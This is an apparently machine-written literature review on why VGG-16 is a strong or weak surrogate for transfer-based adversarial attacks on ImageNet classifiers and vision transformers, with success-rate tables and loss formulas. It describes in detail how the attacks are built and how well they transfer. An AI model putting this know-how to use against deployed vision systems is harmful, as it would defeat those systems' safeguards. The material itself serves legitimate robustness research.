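VGG-16 is the better surrogate in almost every comparison, by more than 20 points on ordinary targets under FGSM and MI-FGSM. This is some of the cleanest evidence for a VGG advantage on ImageNet, because none of the targets belongs to either surrogate's family and the attacks use the usual budget.

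Under DIM, VGG-16's lead over ResNet-152 on ordinary targets disappears. We would expect this from the style-transfer parallel if random transformations fix a weakness that ResNets have and VGG doesn't. On adversarially trained targets, VGG-16 still leads by 20 points under DIM. Those targets should depend more on robust features, so VGG-16's perturbations may change more of those features than ResNet-152's do. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure features directly.

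With VGG-16 as the surrogate for both attacks, SSP fooled the ordinary targets about nine percentage points more often than DIM. It also pushed images further from their original class, leaving the correct label in the targets' top five for 16% of images, compared with 41% under DIM. SSP ran for 100 steps and the other iterative attacks for ten, but extra steps would not have closed the gap. In a separate test with Inception-v3 as the target, MI-FGSM and DIM had nearly reached full strength after ten steps, and I-FGSM got weaker with more.

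Fast Feature Fool, the universal attack on activations, showed no clear VGG advantage. The weakness is probably in the attack, which doesn't use the image it perturbs, and not in VGG's features. Another possible explanation is that VGG's strength lies in the gradient of its classification loss, but SSP doesn't use that loss either, and it is the strongest attack in the table on ordinary targets. When Naseer and colleagues ran Fast Feature Fool from VGG-16, the same three targets misclassified only 33.8% of images.

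### Skip connections and peaked activations

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos doubted that learned robustness explains style transfer, because a VGG with random weights transfers style about as well as a trained one. An untrained network can't have learned robust features, so they looked for the cause in the architecture.

They built a series of networks with random weights. Removing the skip connections from ResNet-50 greatly improved style transfer. Making the network more like VGG, with 3 × 3 filters, simpler blocks and max-pooling, helped a little more. When they added skip connections to this VGG-like network, all the gains vanished and it produced the worst images in the comparison. They also varied depth, width, filter size and batch normalization, and concluded that skip connections were the main cause of the poor results.

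Their explanation starts from the ReLU that follows each addition in a standard ResNet:

F_l = ReLU(R(F_{l−1}) + F_{l−1})

F_{l−1} is never negative because it has already passed through a ReLU. A large activation therefore stays large unless the residual module R produces an equally large negative value, and producing one can create new large values in other channels. As a result, a few very large activations dominate the rest in deep layers.

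They measured this by converting a layer's activations into probabilities with a softmax and computing the entropy. On their scale, four equal activations have the maximum entropy of 1, while activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have an entropy of about 0.007. Entropy fell with depth in the networks with skip connections and stayed high in those without. The style loss squares its errors, so a few huge entries in the Gram matrix dominate it, and optimization does little to match the other patterns in the painting.

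Smoothing the activations with a softmax before computing the losses largely fixed the problem. In a study with paid online raters, 83% preferred the trained ResNet-50's images with smoothing to those without it, and 67% preferred them to the standard VGG's. Smoothing made almost no difference for VGG.

Wang and colleagues ran no transfer attacks, and the attack experiments by Benz, Wu, Guo and their colleagues didn't measure entropy, so any link between entropy and VGG's strength as a surrogate is a conjecture. The link is most plausible for attacks like SSP. If a few channels of a ResNet layer dominate the distance that SSP maximizes, the attack may use its perturbation budget to change those channels, which may be peculiar to that network. Smoothing a ResNet-50's activations before running SSP would test this. If peaked activations are the problem, the resulting attacks should transfer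 about as well as those made with VGG-16.

The conjecture is weaker for attacks that use the classification loss, because Benz and colleagues' best ordinary surrogate kept all its skip connections. Normalization mattered a lot for their attacks but was not the main cause in the style-transfer experiments. VGG can also do style transfer with random weights, whereas the quality of VGG-19 as a surrogate changed considerably with its learned weights.

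### Does reliance on texture predict transfer?

The other possible explanation is texture. VGG's Gram matrices capture texture very well, so VGG might classify mainly by texture. If most ImageNet classifiers do the same, a perturbation that disrupts the textures VGG uses could also fool them.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured how much four networks rely on texture. They used style transfer to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture come from different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly. The networks and ten human participants then sorted the images into 16 categories. The shape share is the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either shape or texture.

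| Classifier | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |

VGG-16 relies most on texture, and reliance on texture seems at first to predict transfer well. In Liu and colleagues' FGSM results, VGG-16 was a better surrogate than ResNet-50, which was better than GoogLeNet, the same order as their reliance on texture. AlexNet, last in the table, was not among the best surrogates in 2018.

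The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because two rankings of three networks agree by chance one time in six. ResNet-50 also had two other ResNets among its four targets in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide a check on the lower half of the table. Perturbations computed on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 41.5% for those computed on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet and AlexNet differ in texture share by more than twice as much as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 do, so the gap should have been clear if texture share explained transfer.

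The measurement may also exaggerate VGG's texture bias. The conflict images came from a style-transfer method that matches the activations of a VGG, so their textures may be especially convincing to VGG-16. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues filled object outlines with textures instead of using style transfer. All the networks leaned towards texture less on these images, but the images don't separate shape from texture cleanly, and the researchers found them much harder to interpret.

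Showing that reliance on texture causes transfer requires changing that reliance while keeping the network's architecture the same, so a ranking of a few networks can't show it. Geirhos and colleagues made this change by repainting every ImageNet training image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape share of 81%. If relying on texture makes a network a good surrogate, this network should be a poor one.

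*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) tested a similar ResNet-50, trained on both ordinary and stylized images, as the target of perturbations made with edge-detection networks. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, it was six points less accurate under MI-FGSM and six points more accurate under a variant of that attack. Reducing a target's reliance on texture therefore doesn't consistently protect it, and the experiment didn't test whether doing so makes a network a better surrogate.

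Adversarial training gives a better test of the texture explanation, and the result goes against it. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), a study of reusing networks for new classification tasks, reports that adversarially trained ResNet-50s are less biased towards texture than ordinary ones. In Awad and colleagues' ostrich example, the adversarially trained network also relied less on texture than the ordinary one. Yet adversarially trained ResNet-50s were much better surrogates than ordinary ones in Benz and colleagues' experiments.

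*StyLess* (2023) supports the same conclusion with an attack. It inserts instance normalization into a surrogate to create versions that depend less on style features, then raises the loss of the original and modified versions together. This transferred significantly better than attacking the original alone. Attacking several versions at once may account for part of the gain, but relying less on style didn't hurt transfer.

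### Where the two explanations disagree

VGG-16 is both texture-reliant and robust in its early layers, so it can't show which property matters for transfer. AlexNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 are more useful for this question because each has only one of these properties, or has both to different degrees.

| Surrogate | Reliance on texture | First layers | Strength as a surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
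| VGG-16 | highest of the four | nearly as robust as the adv. trained ResNet-50's | strong |
| ResNet-50 | high | less robust | ahead of or behind VGG, depending on the study |
| AlexNet | lowest of the four | nearly as robust as the adv. trained ResNet-50's | weak |
| ResNet-50, adv. trained | lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's | robust | very strong |

If texture mattered most, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 should be a worse surrogate than the ordinary one. If robust early layers were enough, AlexNet should be about as good as VGG-16. AlexNet was a weaker surrogate than VGG even under SSP, which uses intermediate features directly, so its weakness isn't limited to attacks that use the classification loss.

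Robust early layers still look like the better explanation, because AlexNet's failure has a plausible cause. An attacker needs gradients that don't depend on faint patterns but do alter features the target models use. AlexNet's later layers may have learned features too different from those of modern networks, so its gradients would be steady but alter the wrong features. The texture explanation has no comparable way to account for adversarial training.

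The robustness ratio R(f) would be easy to measure on the networks whose transfer rates Benz and colleagues already published. If robust early layers drive transfer, VGG-19 without batch normalization should have a lower R in its first layers than VGG-19 with it, and the ResNet-50 without normalization should have the lowest of the four. The measurement would need both small perturbations and ones as large as 16, because a layer that is robust to tiny changes may not be robust to the larger ones that attackers use.

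## Targeted attacks that seek one chosen wrong label

VGG-16 is a much weaker surrogate than ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) made targeted perturbations on four ImageNet networks with the usual perturbation budget of 16. DenseNet-121 gave the chosen label to 72.5% of the images perturbed on ResNet-50, but to only 13.2% of those perturbed on VGG-16.

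Su and colleagues reported in 2018 that VGGs were also the leading surrogates for targeted attacks. Later targeted studies may have tested a different kind of VGG, because they seem to have used versions with batch normalization.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

An untargeted attack can succeed by accident. In a made-up example, a target model scores a photograph 10 for "cat", 9 for "dog" and −2 for "fire engine". A perturbation meant to produce "fire engine" lowers the cat score to 8 and raises the fire engine score to 4. The model now outputs "dog", which counts as a success only for an untargeted attack, although the perturbation moved both scores in the intended direction.

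The choice of label therefore matters a lot. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 83.8% of images when the chosen label was the second most likely for the original photograph, and on 52.8% when it was the least likely of the 1,000.

Networks also differ more in how an image must change to reach a given label than in how it must change to leave the correct one. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the gradient towards a chosen class, which usually points in different directions in different networks. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds that networks tend to focus on the same part of an image for the correct object, but on different parts for the chosen wrong object.

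They measured this with heat maps of the regions that most affect a label's score. After an ordinary targeted attack on VGG-16, its region covered about 38% of the region used by ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, and 25% of Inception-v3's. They give no such figures for other surrogates, so we can't tell whether the mismatch explains why VGG-16 ranks below ResNet-50.

### The logit loss

Most targeted attacks before 2020 lowered the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label t. If z_t is the surrogate's output score (its logit) for that label and p_t the probability after the softmax, then

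L_CE = −log p_t, with ∂L_CE/∂z_t = p_t − 1

At p_t = 0.5 this derivative is −0.5, and at p_t = 0.999 it is −0.001. The surrogate becomes confident within a few steps, after which the gradient nearly vanishes. Zhao and colleagues replaced the loss with the score itself:

L_logit = −z_t, with ∂L_logit/∂z_t = −1

This derivative stays the same however confident the surrogate is, so the attack can keep raising the score.

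The vanishing gradient is probably only part of the reason, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Written out in full, the cross-entropy gradient is

∇ₓL_CE = −(1 − p_t) · (∇ₓz_t − Σ q_j ∇ₓz_j)

where the sum runs over all other labels and q_j is label j's share of the remaining probability. The shrinking factor 1 − p_t has no effect on the signs until it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sum does affect them. It spends part of the budget on pushing down the labels that compete with t on the surrogate, and those may not be the main competitors on the target.

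The C&W loss also lowers a competing label's score. An earlier version of the Zhao paper reports that this loss did about 20% worse than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) compared the losses step by step on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the chosen label's score and its lead over other labels rose quickly in the first few iterations, while the logit loss kept increasing both.

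Zhao and colleagues also ran the attacks for much longer, using 300 steps of size 2. Earlier targeted studies had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as untargeted ones do, but targeted transfer was still rising at that point. The longer attacks combined momentum, gradient blurring and the random resizing of DI-FGSM. Random resizing by itself gave a substantial gain, while momentum or blurring by itself made little difference.

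### VGG-16 against three other surrogates

The test used 1,000 ImageNet-like images, each with a wrong label assigned in advance. The table gives the percentage of images that received exactly that label after 300 steps with the logit loss.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7 | – | 38.7 | 7.6 |
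| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 13.2 | – | 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 | – |

The surrogates rank in the same order in every column: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16, Inception-v3. VGG-16 trails by a large margin even when the target is Inception-v3, which belongs to none of the other three families.

The ranking of the weakest surrogates depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, VGG-16 was the worst of the four, with targeted success rates of 0.6% on ResNet-50 and 0.1% on DenseNet-121, compared with 2.4% and 2.9% for Inception-v3. More steps helped VGG-16 but left it far behind ResNet-50. Against DenseNet-121 with the logit loss, VGG-16's success rate rose from 3.6% after 20 steps to 11.7% after 100 and 13.2% after 300, while ResNet-50's rose from 29.3% to 63.3% and 72.5%.

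Zhao and colleagues suggest that skip connections explain the order, since ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have them and the other two networks don't. They cite the skip gradient paper by Wu and colleagues, which tested no surrogates without skip connections. The four networks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 also differ from each other by about 24 points on VGG-16, even though both have skip connections.

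Batch normalization is another possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues label the network VGG-16 in this table, but for another experiment in the same paper they name the version with batch normalization. Zeng and colleagues state that their VGG-16 has it, and their rates for the same attack are almost identical to Zhao's, at 10.6% on ResNet-50, 12.8% on DenseNet-121 and 0.8% on Inception-v3. The two studies very probably used the same surrogate. If so, the table compares ResNet-50 with the VGG-16 version that is the weaker surrogate, judging by the untargeted results of Benz and colleagues.

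### Could both results be right?

Su and colleagues used a softer criterion, larger budgets, fewer steps and different weights than Zhao and colleagues. Any of these differences might have put the VGGs ahead in 2018.

Their criterion only required the chosen label to reach the target's top five. The made-up fire engine, with a score of 4, could easily meet it. A surrogate that pushes many images partway toward the chosen label could therefore do better than others on this measure but worse on exact matches. But Liu and colleagues used the same top-five rule and found no meaningful VGG advantage, so the rule alone doesn't produce one.

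The difference in perturbation budget is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 2018 heatmaps for I-FGSM use budgets from 25.5 to 76.5, while the later comparisons between surrogates stop at 16. At 76.5 the perturbation can cover much of the photograph, and the target may be responding mainly to the added pattern. The surrogate that produces the most widely recognized pattern may not be the most effective one at a budget of 16.

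Some of the 2018 evidence comes from a weak attack. Targeted FGSM produced the chosen label in under 3% of cases even on the network it attacked directly, and a larger perturbation budget lowered that rate, so its ranking of surrogates means little. Ten-step I-FGSM worked well on the surrogates themselves, so its ranking deserves more weight.

A weak attack alone doesn't restore VGG's lead. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, tested plain PGD at a budget of 16. Images perturbed on VGG-19 with batch normalization received the chosen label from four other networks only 0.2 to 0.3% of the time. The rates were 1.0 to 1.8% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and 0.9 to 1.9% with ResNet-50. Each rate comes from ten chosen labels with 49,950 images per label, so the order doesn't depend on a few images.

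The remaining possible explanation is the networks themselves. The 2018 VGGs had no batch normalization, and removing it from VGG-19 added almost 16 points to untargeted transfer in Benz and colleagues' test. A gain of that size would more than double VGG-16's targeted rates, but VGG-16 would still be far behind ResNet-50 against DenseNet-121.

Another result by Naseer and colleagues points the other way. Targeted perturbations made against DenseNets and ResNets worked better on VGGs with batch normalization than on VGGs without it. They conclude that normalization makes a target more vulnerable. Alternatively, normalized networks may learn more similar representations of each class, in which case the original VGG-16, without batch normalization, might be an even worse surrogate for modern targets. Running the logit attack from both versions of VGG-16 would show which explanation is right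 and would take very little compute.

### Generators and later attacks

Naseer and colleagues mainly tested a different kind of attack, which they call TTP. They trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbed one, instead of optimizing each image separately. They clipped the generator's output to the budget and passed it through the frozen surrogate. Training pulled the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed images towards its outputs for 1,300 real photographs of the chosen class. The loss compares whole distributions of outputs, and also how similar the images in a batch are to one another. Each generator is trained for one surrogate and one chosen class.

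The table shows their success rates in percent at a budget of 16, averaged over ten chosen classes. WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more channels.

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 with batch norm. | 45.8 | 45.9 | 27.2 | 32.6 |
| Four VGGs with batch norm., together | 71.4 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 68.7 | 57.1 | 56.8 |
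| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | – | 80.6 | 78.3 |

The order is the same as in Zhao and colleagues' table. Even an ensemble of four VGGs with 11 to 19 layers did worse than a single ResNet-50. The last two columns favour ResNet-50, since both targets are residual networks, but it also beat VGG-19 by 36 points on DenseNet-121.

VGG-19 gained more from TTP than ResNet-50 did. With GAP, an older generator attack that relies on the surrogate's classification loss, the rates on DenseNet-121 were 16.2% from VGG-19 and 71.7% from ResNet-50. With TTP, they were 45.8% and 81.6%. Some of VGG's weakness in targeted attacks therefore seems to come from the loss, as the improvement from replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss also suggests.

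Zeng and colleagues tested six targeted attacks on the same four surrogates as Zhao and colleagues, with 200 steps and a budget of 16. They ran each attack with and without an added step that cuts the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, pads each back to full size with a constant colour, and attacks the nine padded blocks and the whole image together. This is meant to place features of the chosen object in many parts of the image, so that some fall in a region the target model uses to classify the image.

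Swin, a vision transformer, is the only target attacked from all four surrogates, so it gives the fairest comparison between them. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the six attacks. CFM, the strongest of the six, mixes the features of other images into the surrogate's layers during the attack.

| Surrogate | Logit | Logit with blocks | CFM | CFM with blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
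| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 54.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.5 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 43.4 |
| VGG-16 with batch norm. | 6.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 11.4 |

The order was the same again, although under CFM with blocks Inception-v3 has a slightly higher average over all targets than VGG-16 (26.8% against 26.1%). This is only because VGG-16's average includes Inception-v3, the hardest target, and Inception-v3's own average doesn't.

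*AIM* (2025), which also trains a generator, uses ResNet-152 as the surrogate for targeted attacks because of its high transferability, and VGG-16 for untargeted ones. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs targeted attacks for 300 steps, but by default only from ResNet-50, so it doesn't compare surrogates.

### Which explanations fit the targeted results?

These targeted experiments don't contradict the normalization explanation for VGG's success in untargeted attacks, because the VGGs that did badly appear to have had batch normalization. Wu and Zhu found that normalized VGGs were poor surrogates in untargeted attacks too.

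It is harder to explain why a lack of skip connections would help VGG in untargeted attacks but not in targeted ones, where the two networks with skip connections lead by a wide margin.

Smooth or nearly linear gradients should help in both targeted and untargeted attacks, and they do when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. In Naseer and colleagues' comparison, plain PGD had a targeted success rate of 1.9% against DenseNet-121. The skip gradient method reached 25.9%, and adding linear backpropagation raised this to 34.5%. If the original VGG-16 has steadier gradients than a ResNet, it should also have some advantage in targeted attacks, but none of these studies tested this.

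Naseer and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack ResNet-50s that had been trained differently. A target trained on both ordinary and stylized photographs gave the chosen label to 87.4% of images. A target trained only on stylized photographs, whose textures don't predict the class, did so for 30.2%. This suggests that targeted perturbations carry a lot of texture. VGG-16 relied on texture more than the other networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, so it should be an excellent targeted surrogate.

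Zhao and colleagues think targeted and untargeted attacks depend on different features. When they removed the perturbation budget, the perturbations began to look like the chosen class, so they argue that targeted transfer needs robust features that people also recognize, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with non-robust ones. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that slight adversarial training, which should strengthen robust features, raised the logit attack's targeted success rate from 13.4% to 23.2% when transferring from ResNet-50 to Swin. But Benz and colleagues credit robust features for good untargeted transfer as well. If they are right, a surrogate that excels at one kind of attack because of such features should also be good at the other.

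VGG-16 seems to have clear patterns for each class. Zhao and colleagues optimized one perturbation per class on a plain grey image and added it to all 1,000 photographs. When tested on the network used to produce it, the perturbation led to the chosen label for 65.9% of images on VGG-16, 22.8% on ResNet-50, 21.8% on DenseNet-121 and 4.7% on Inception-v3. Wei and colleagues had found that perturbations which work on many images also tend to transfer better in targeted attacks, but they compared attack methods on one network. The relationship doesn't hold across networks, since VGG-16's perturbations work on by far the most images but are among the least transferable.

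VGG-16 may share with other networks the general features that an attacker needs to disrupt, but not the more specific ones that add up to a particular class. This would explain both sets of results. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which averaged 98.4% untargeted success from VGG-16, credits the network's simpler and more generic features. Naseer and colleagues' earlier feature attack, which worked best from a middle layer of VGG, also fits this explanation. Pushing an image's middle-layer features towards those of a photograph of the chosen class would test it directly. An older attack does roughly this, but it succeeded on under 1% of images with VGG-19 as the surrogate and at most 2% with ResNet-50, rates too low for a useful comparison of the two surrogates.

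## Vision transformer targets and the attack methods of 2025 and 2026

How VGG-16 compares with other surrogates depends on the attack. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (March 2026), Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues ran eight attacks from ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 against nine targets, with a nominal perturbation budget of 16. VGG-16 was the worst of the three surrogates under one attack and the best under another, on both convolutional targets and vision transformers.

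Vision transformers are harder targets for a VGG surrogate because they don't rely on sliding filters. The standard version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each attention layer updates every patch's list with a weighted mix of the lists from all patches. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas VGG's first filters cover 3 × 3 pixels. PiT, one of the four transformer targets, adds pooling layers between stages. Swin and Visformer are closer to convolutional networks. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges patches as it goes deeper, and Visformer combines attention with convolutions.

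### Three surrogates under eight attacks

The five convolutional targets were the three surrogates plus MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The paper's averages include the surrogate itself as a target, and each ResNet's average also includes the other ResNet. The table below leaves out all three surrogates as targets. It gives one average success rate, in percent, for MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 and another for the four transformers. LTA is the paper's own method.

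| Attack | ResNet-50, convolutional | ResNet-152, convolutional | VGG-16, convolutional | ResNet-50, transformers | ResNet-152, transformers | VGG-16, transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GI-FGSM | 57.3 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 36.7 |
| ANDA | 78.1 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 50.2 |
| MFAA | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 45.5 | 59.9 | 43.6 |
| BFA | 89.3 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 72.8 | 82.5 | 61.7 |
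| ILPD | 78.6 | 81.0 | 91.7 | 61.0 | 67.6 | 63.8 |
| P2FA | 90.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 46.0 |
| DiffAttack | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.7 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| LTA | 87.2 | 87.9 | 99.2 | 86.5 | 91.7 | 97.2 |

VGG-16 is the best surrogate for the two convolutional targets under every attack except P2FA. ResNet-152 is the best surrogate for the transformers under six of the eight attacks, and VGG-16 is clearly the best only under LTA.

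Shaar and colleagues used one random seed for all runs and one set of weights per network. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, before counting any variation between runs. VGG-16's lead of 0.9 points on transformers under DiffAttack is smaller than that error, so it isn't evidence of a real difference. Gaps of 20 or 30 points are too large to come from the choice of images.

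How far VGG-16 trails ResNet-152 depends a lot on the kind of transformer. Across the seven attacks other than LTA, the average gap was 22 points on ViT and PiT but only 7 on Visformer and Swin. Under ILPD, VGG-16 beat ResNet-152 on Visformer (83.2% against 75.8%) and Swin (79.0% against 71.5%) but trailed it by 22 points on ViT. This would make sense if VGG-16's perturbations mostly alter local patterns used by convolutional networks and the transformers that more closely resemble them. However, the two groups of transformers differ in other ways, and none of these studies tested that explanation.

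ResNet-152 was also a better surrogate than ResNet-50 against the transformers under all eight attacks, by 5 to 15 points. In earlier experiments on convolutional targets, very deep ResNets were often worse surrogates than shallow ones, but this doesn't seem to be true for these transformers.

### GI-FGSM: the gradient with a running start

GI-FGSM is the closest of the eight to the attacks that gave VGG its reputation. It uses the gradient of the classification loss and adds momentum, as MI-FGSM does. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), which introduced it, gives the update as

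gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + S · α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The running sum g is the momentum, and μ controls how fast old gradients fade. If μ = 1 and one pixel's normalized gradient is 3, then 2, then −1, the running sum is 3, then 5, then 4. The pixel's value therefore keeps rising on the third step, where I-FGSM would lower it.

The attack first takes a few exploratory steps, each S times the usual size. It then returns to the original image, keeps the accumulated momentum, and runs with the usual step size (S = 1). The large steps give the momentum a direction that holds over a wide region around the image, which helps the attack avoid poor local optima.

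VGG-16 beat ResNet-152 by almost 8 points on the two convolutional targets and lost to it by 8 on the transformers. The first result agrees with the comparison by Naseer and colleagues, where VGG-16 beat a ResNet-152 under MI-FGSM against Inception targets. Perturbation size can't explain VGG-16's lead on the convolutional targets, because the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from the image-quality scores that Shaar and colleagues report, is about 13 on the 0–255 scale for all three surrogates. The direction of VGG-16's perturbations must therefore suit MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 better.

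### P2FA: changing features before pixels

*Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) works on the activations of a middle layer. It assumes that different networks share critical features, so damaging those features in the surrogate should also damage them in the target. Attacks of this kind must estimate how much each feature matters. FIA, an older attack, does this by randomly masking parts of the image many times and averaging the gradient with respect to each feature over the masked copies. Most such attacks then adjust the pixels to weaken the important features. P2FA instead changes the features directly several times, guided by their importance, and then looks for pixel changes that reproduce the altered features.

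Switching from GI-FGSM to P2FA helped the ResNets far more than VGG-16. On the transformers, it raised the success rate by 39 points for ResNet-50 and 36 for ResNet-152, but by only 9 for VGG-16. On ViT, VGG-16 did slightly worse with P2FA (15.2%) than with GI-FGSM (16.7%). Among the convolutional targets, the three surrogates were within two points of each other on MobileNet-v2. VGG-16 ranked last on the convolutional targets because of Inception-v3, which it fooled 69.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for ResNet-152.

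A plausible reason is that the importance scores come from the surrogate's classifier. If VGG-16 bases its decisions on features that ViT doesn't use, an attack that concentrates on those features will strongly affect VGG-16 but barely affect ViT. Under P2FA, VGG-16's perturbations were slightly larger than the ResNets' (about 12.6 per pixel value against 11.5 and 11.9), so its weaker result wasn't due to using less of the perturbation budget.

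VGG-16 isn't a weak surrogate for feature attacks in general, though. Under BFA, which gives less weight to features specific to the surrogate and more to shared ones, VGG-16 led on the convolutional targets. It led by more than 10 points under ILPD, which mixes the middle-layer features of the original and perturbed images during the attack. Naseer and colleagues' feature attack had also worked well from VGG-16. The problem may therefore be something specific to P2FA, such as the layer it attacks. Shaar and colleagues ran each competing method with its recommended settings, and settings that suit a ResNet may not suit a VGG.

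### LTA: searching among images a decoder can draw

LTA changes an image through the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, instead of adjusting pixels directly. The encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, and the decoder Dec turns a code back into an image. The attack changes the code and then decodes it, which produces smooth changes spread over larger areas rather than fine noise. Shaar and colleagues think such changes affect features that convolutional networks and transformers share.

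The attack minimizes

−(average of J(f(t(Dec(z))), y) over random transformations t) + λ · (average over pixel values of max(0, |Dec(z) − x| − ε))

The first term raises the surrogate's classification loss on four randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image. The second penalizes pixel changes larger than ε. The attack takes 150 steps, and after every tenth step it slightly blurs the change to the code.

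With this method, adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled ViT 93.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for ResNet-152 and 71.3% for ResNet-50. Shaar and colleagues write that VGG-16's results "likely reflect VGG's simpler, more generic feature representations". They didn't test this explanation, and VGG-16 ranked last as a surrogate for P2FA, which targets shared features more directly than LTA does.

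Perturbation size is a better explanation. The formula only penalizes changes above ε, whereas the other pixel-based attacks clip them. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, changing every value by 29 instead of 16 on the 0–255 scale adds 10 × 13/255 = 0.51 to the penalty. The classification loss rises by the same amount when the correct label's probability falls from 10% to 6%, so a small drop in that probability can offset the penalty for exceeding the limit. When Shaar and colleagues varied ε from 4 to 32 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%.

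The image-quality scores show how far the images moved. The paper reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which converts to a root-mean-square change per pixel value:

change = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The table gives the approximate change on the 0–255 scale. Under a strict limit of 16, that change can't exceed 16, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio can't fall below about 24 decibels.

| Surrogate | GI-FGSM | P2FA | DiffAttack | LTA |
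| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 17.9 | 20.3 |
| VGG-16 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 29.4 |

LTA's perturbations exceed the budget with all three surrogates, and VGG-16's are about 50% larger than the ResNets'. Part of the change comes from encoding and decoding the image, which changes it by about 13 and makes the targets misclassify 10.2% of images even when the attack leaves its code unaltered. That part should be the same for every surrogate.

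DiffAttack, which changes images inside a diffusion model, also produces perturbations larger than 16, and they are again largest when VGG-16 is the surrogate. VGG-16 was the best surrogate against the transformers only under these two attacks.

An ablation in the same paper provides a comparison at similar size. Without the blurring of the code, LTA from ResNet-50 succeeded on 98.2% of images on average over all nine networks, with a change of about 26 per pixel value. The standard LTA from VGG-16 succeeded on 98.4% with a change of about 29. Once ResNet-50's images change almost as much as VGG-16's, its deficit of 8.5 points nearly vanishes. (Both averages include the surrogate itself.)

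It isn't clear why VGG-16 produces larger changes under identical settings. The optimizer, Adam, may be responsible because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. As with I-FGSM, steadier gradients would then move the image further in 150 steps. VGG-16's loss may also climb higher than the ResNets' and so outweigh the penalty more easily. Clipping the changes in the decoded images to 16 before testing would show how much of VGG-16's lead depends on their larger size.

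The best surrogate also depended on the attack when the targets were defended. The paper tested five defences: an adversarially trained network, three methods that try to remove the perturbation from the image, and randomized smoothing, which adds noise to several copies of the image and combines the predictions. With LTA, VGG-16 had the highest average success rate across the five defences, at 87.5%, compared with 74.0% for ResNet-152 and 70.8% for ResNet-50. With P2FA it had the lowest, at 34.1%, compared with 51.4% for ResNet-152 and 44.0% for ResNet-50. With GI-FGSM it fell between the two ResNets.

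### A benchmark without VGG as a surrogate

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks with common settings, but it can't confirm any of these rankings because VGG-16 appears only as a target or as one of four networks attacked together. Those four networks together fooled the same transformers on 54.4% of images on average, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, but the benchmark doesn't show how much VGG-16 contributed.

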